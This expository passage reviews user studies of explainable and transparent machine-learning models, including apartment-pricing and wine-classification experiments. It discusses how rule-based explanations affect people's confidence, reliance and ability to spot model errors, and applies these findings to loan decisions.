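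Some studies suggest that rules make people more willing to accept a prediction without making them better at judging it. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often increased people's reliance on AI predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations for models that predict the outcomes of business processes. Among people in the high-accuracy group who saw rules, the average task score barely changed, from 2.27 before the explanation to 2.23 after, yet they were more confident in their decisions than people who saw counterfactuals or feature importance. By contrast, Alufaisan and colleagues found that anchors did not significantly increase confidence.

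Transparency did not clearly improve decisions either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that, on ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices better than people without one but worse than the model itself, so following it more closely would have helped. People who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in its predictions.

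### Noticing the model's mistakes

A loan officer adds little to a model unless they can tell when to overrule it. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could recognize some of its mistakes. Seeing Anchors explanations did not make them significantly better at this.

Seeing inside the model made people worse at it in three of the four apartment experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula values it at

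3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model's price is far too high because the model adds the full amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw only its output. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again did worse than people who saw only the output, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they were warned, which fits the idea that the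 coefficients had been a distraction.

However, the researchers knew how to construct the apartment because they could see the coefficient for bathrooms. Transparency helped them find the model's fault before the test, but it made the same fault harder for participants to notice while pricing apartments. Similarly, at a lender, an auditor with time to study the rules may find a bad one, while a loan officer who sees the same rules beside each application may overlook what is unusual about the applicant.

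These experiments used a linear regression as the transparent model, so they don't show that rule models have the same effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues leave decision trees and rule lists to future work. The black box was the same kind of regression with its coefficients hidden, and it came with no explanation.

### What changes when the rules make the decision

Few experiments compare an explained black box with a rule model that makes the decisions itself. Bell and colleagues come closest, comparing a decision tree with a random forest explained by SHAP. Recent experiments, including those by Cau and Spano and by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, mostly compare different explanations of a black box.

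Bin Rawshan and colleagues' results suggest one benefit of using the rules to make the decision. The researchers asked people to reverse the neural network's prediction by changing a single feature. For wines, people who had learned the tree succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned the linear formula. A computer model of how the participants reasoned indicated that the tree's cut-offs were a poor guide to where the network's output changed. Someone could therefore read the tree correctly and move a wine to a branch with the opposite outcome without reversing the network's prediction. The same change would have worked if the tree had made the decision.

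But people can still forget a rule model's rules or fail to use them. The computer model also estimated that people who had learned the tree relied on whichever feature came to mind in about 43% of these attempts, which was fast but rarely successful. Even if the lender correctly gives "late payment AND high debt" as the reason for a refusal, an applicant who also has a new job may pay off only the debt, without checking the other rule.

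Replacing a black box with a rule model therefore guarantees that the reasons are the real ones, but a company still has to test whether people use them well. It should run separate tests for applicants, who need to predict the effect of a change, and for loan officers, who need to notice bad decisions. Based on the apartment experiments, the company could ask officers for their own judgement before showing them the model's, and flag unusual applications. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them, but they did not test this.
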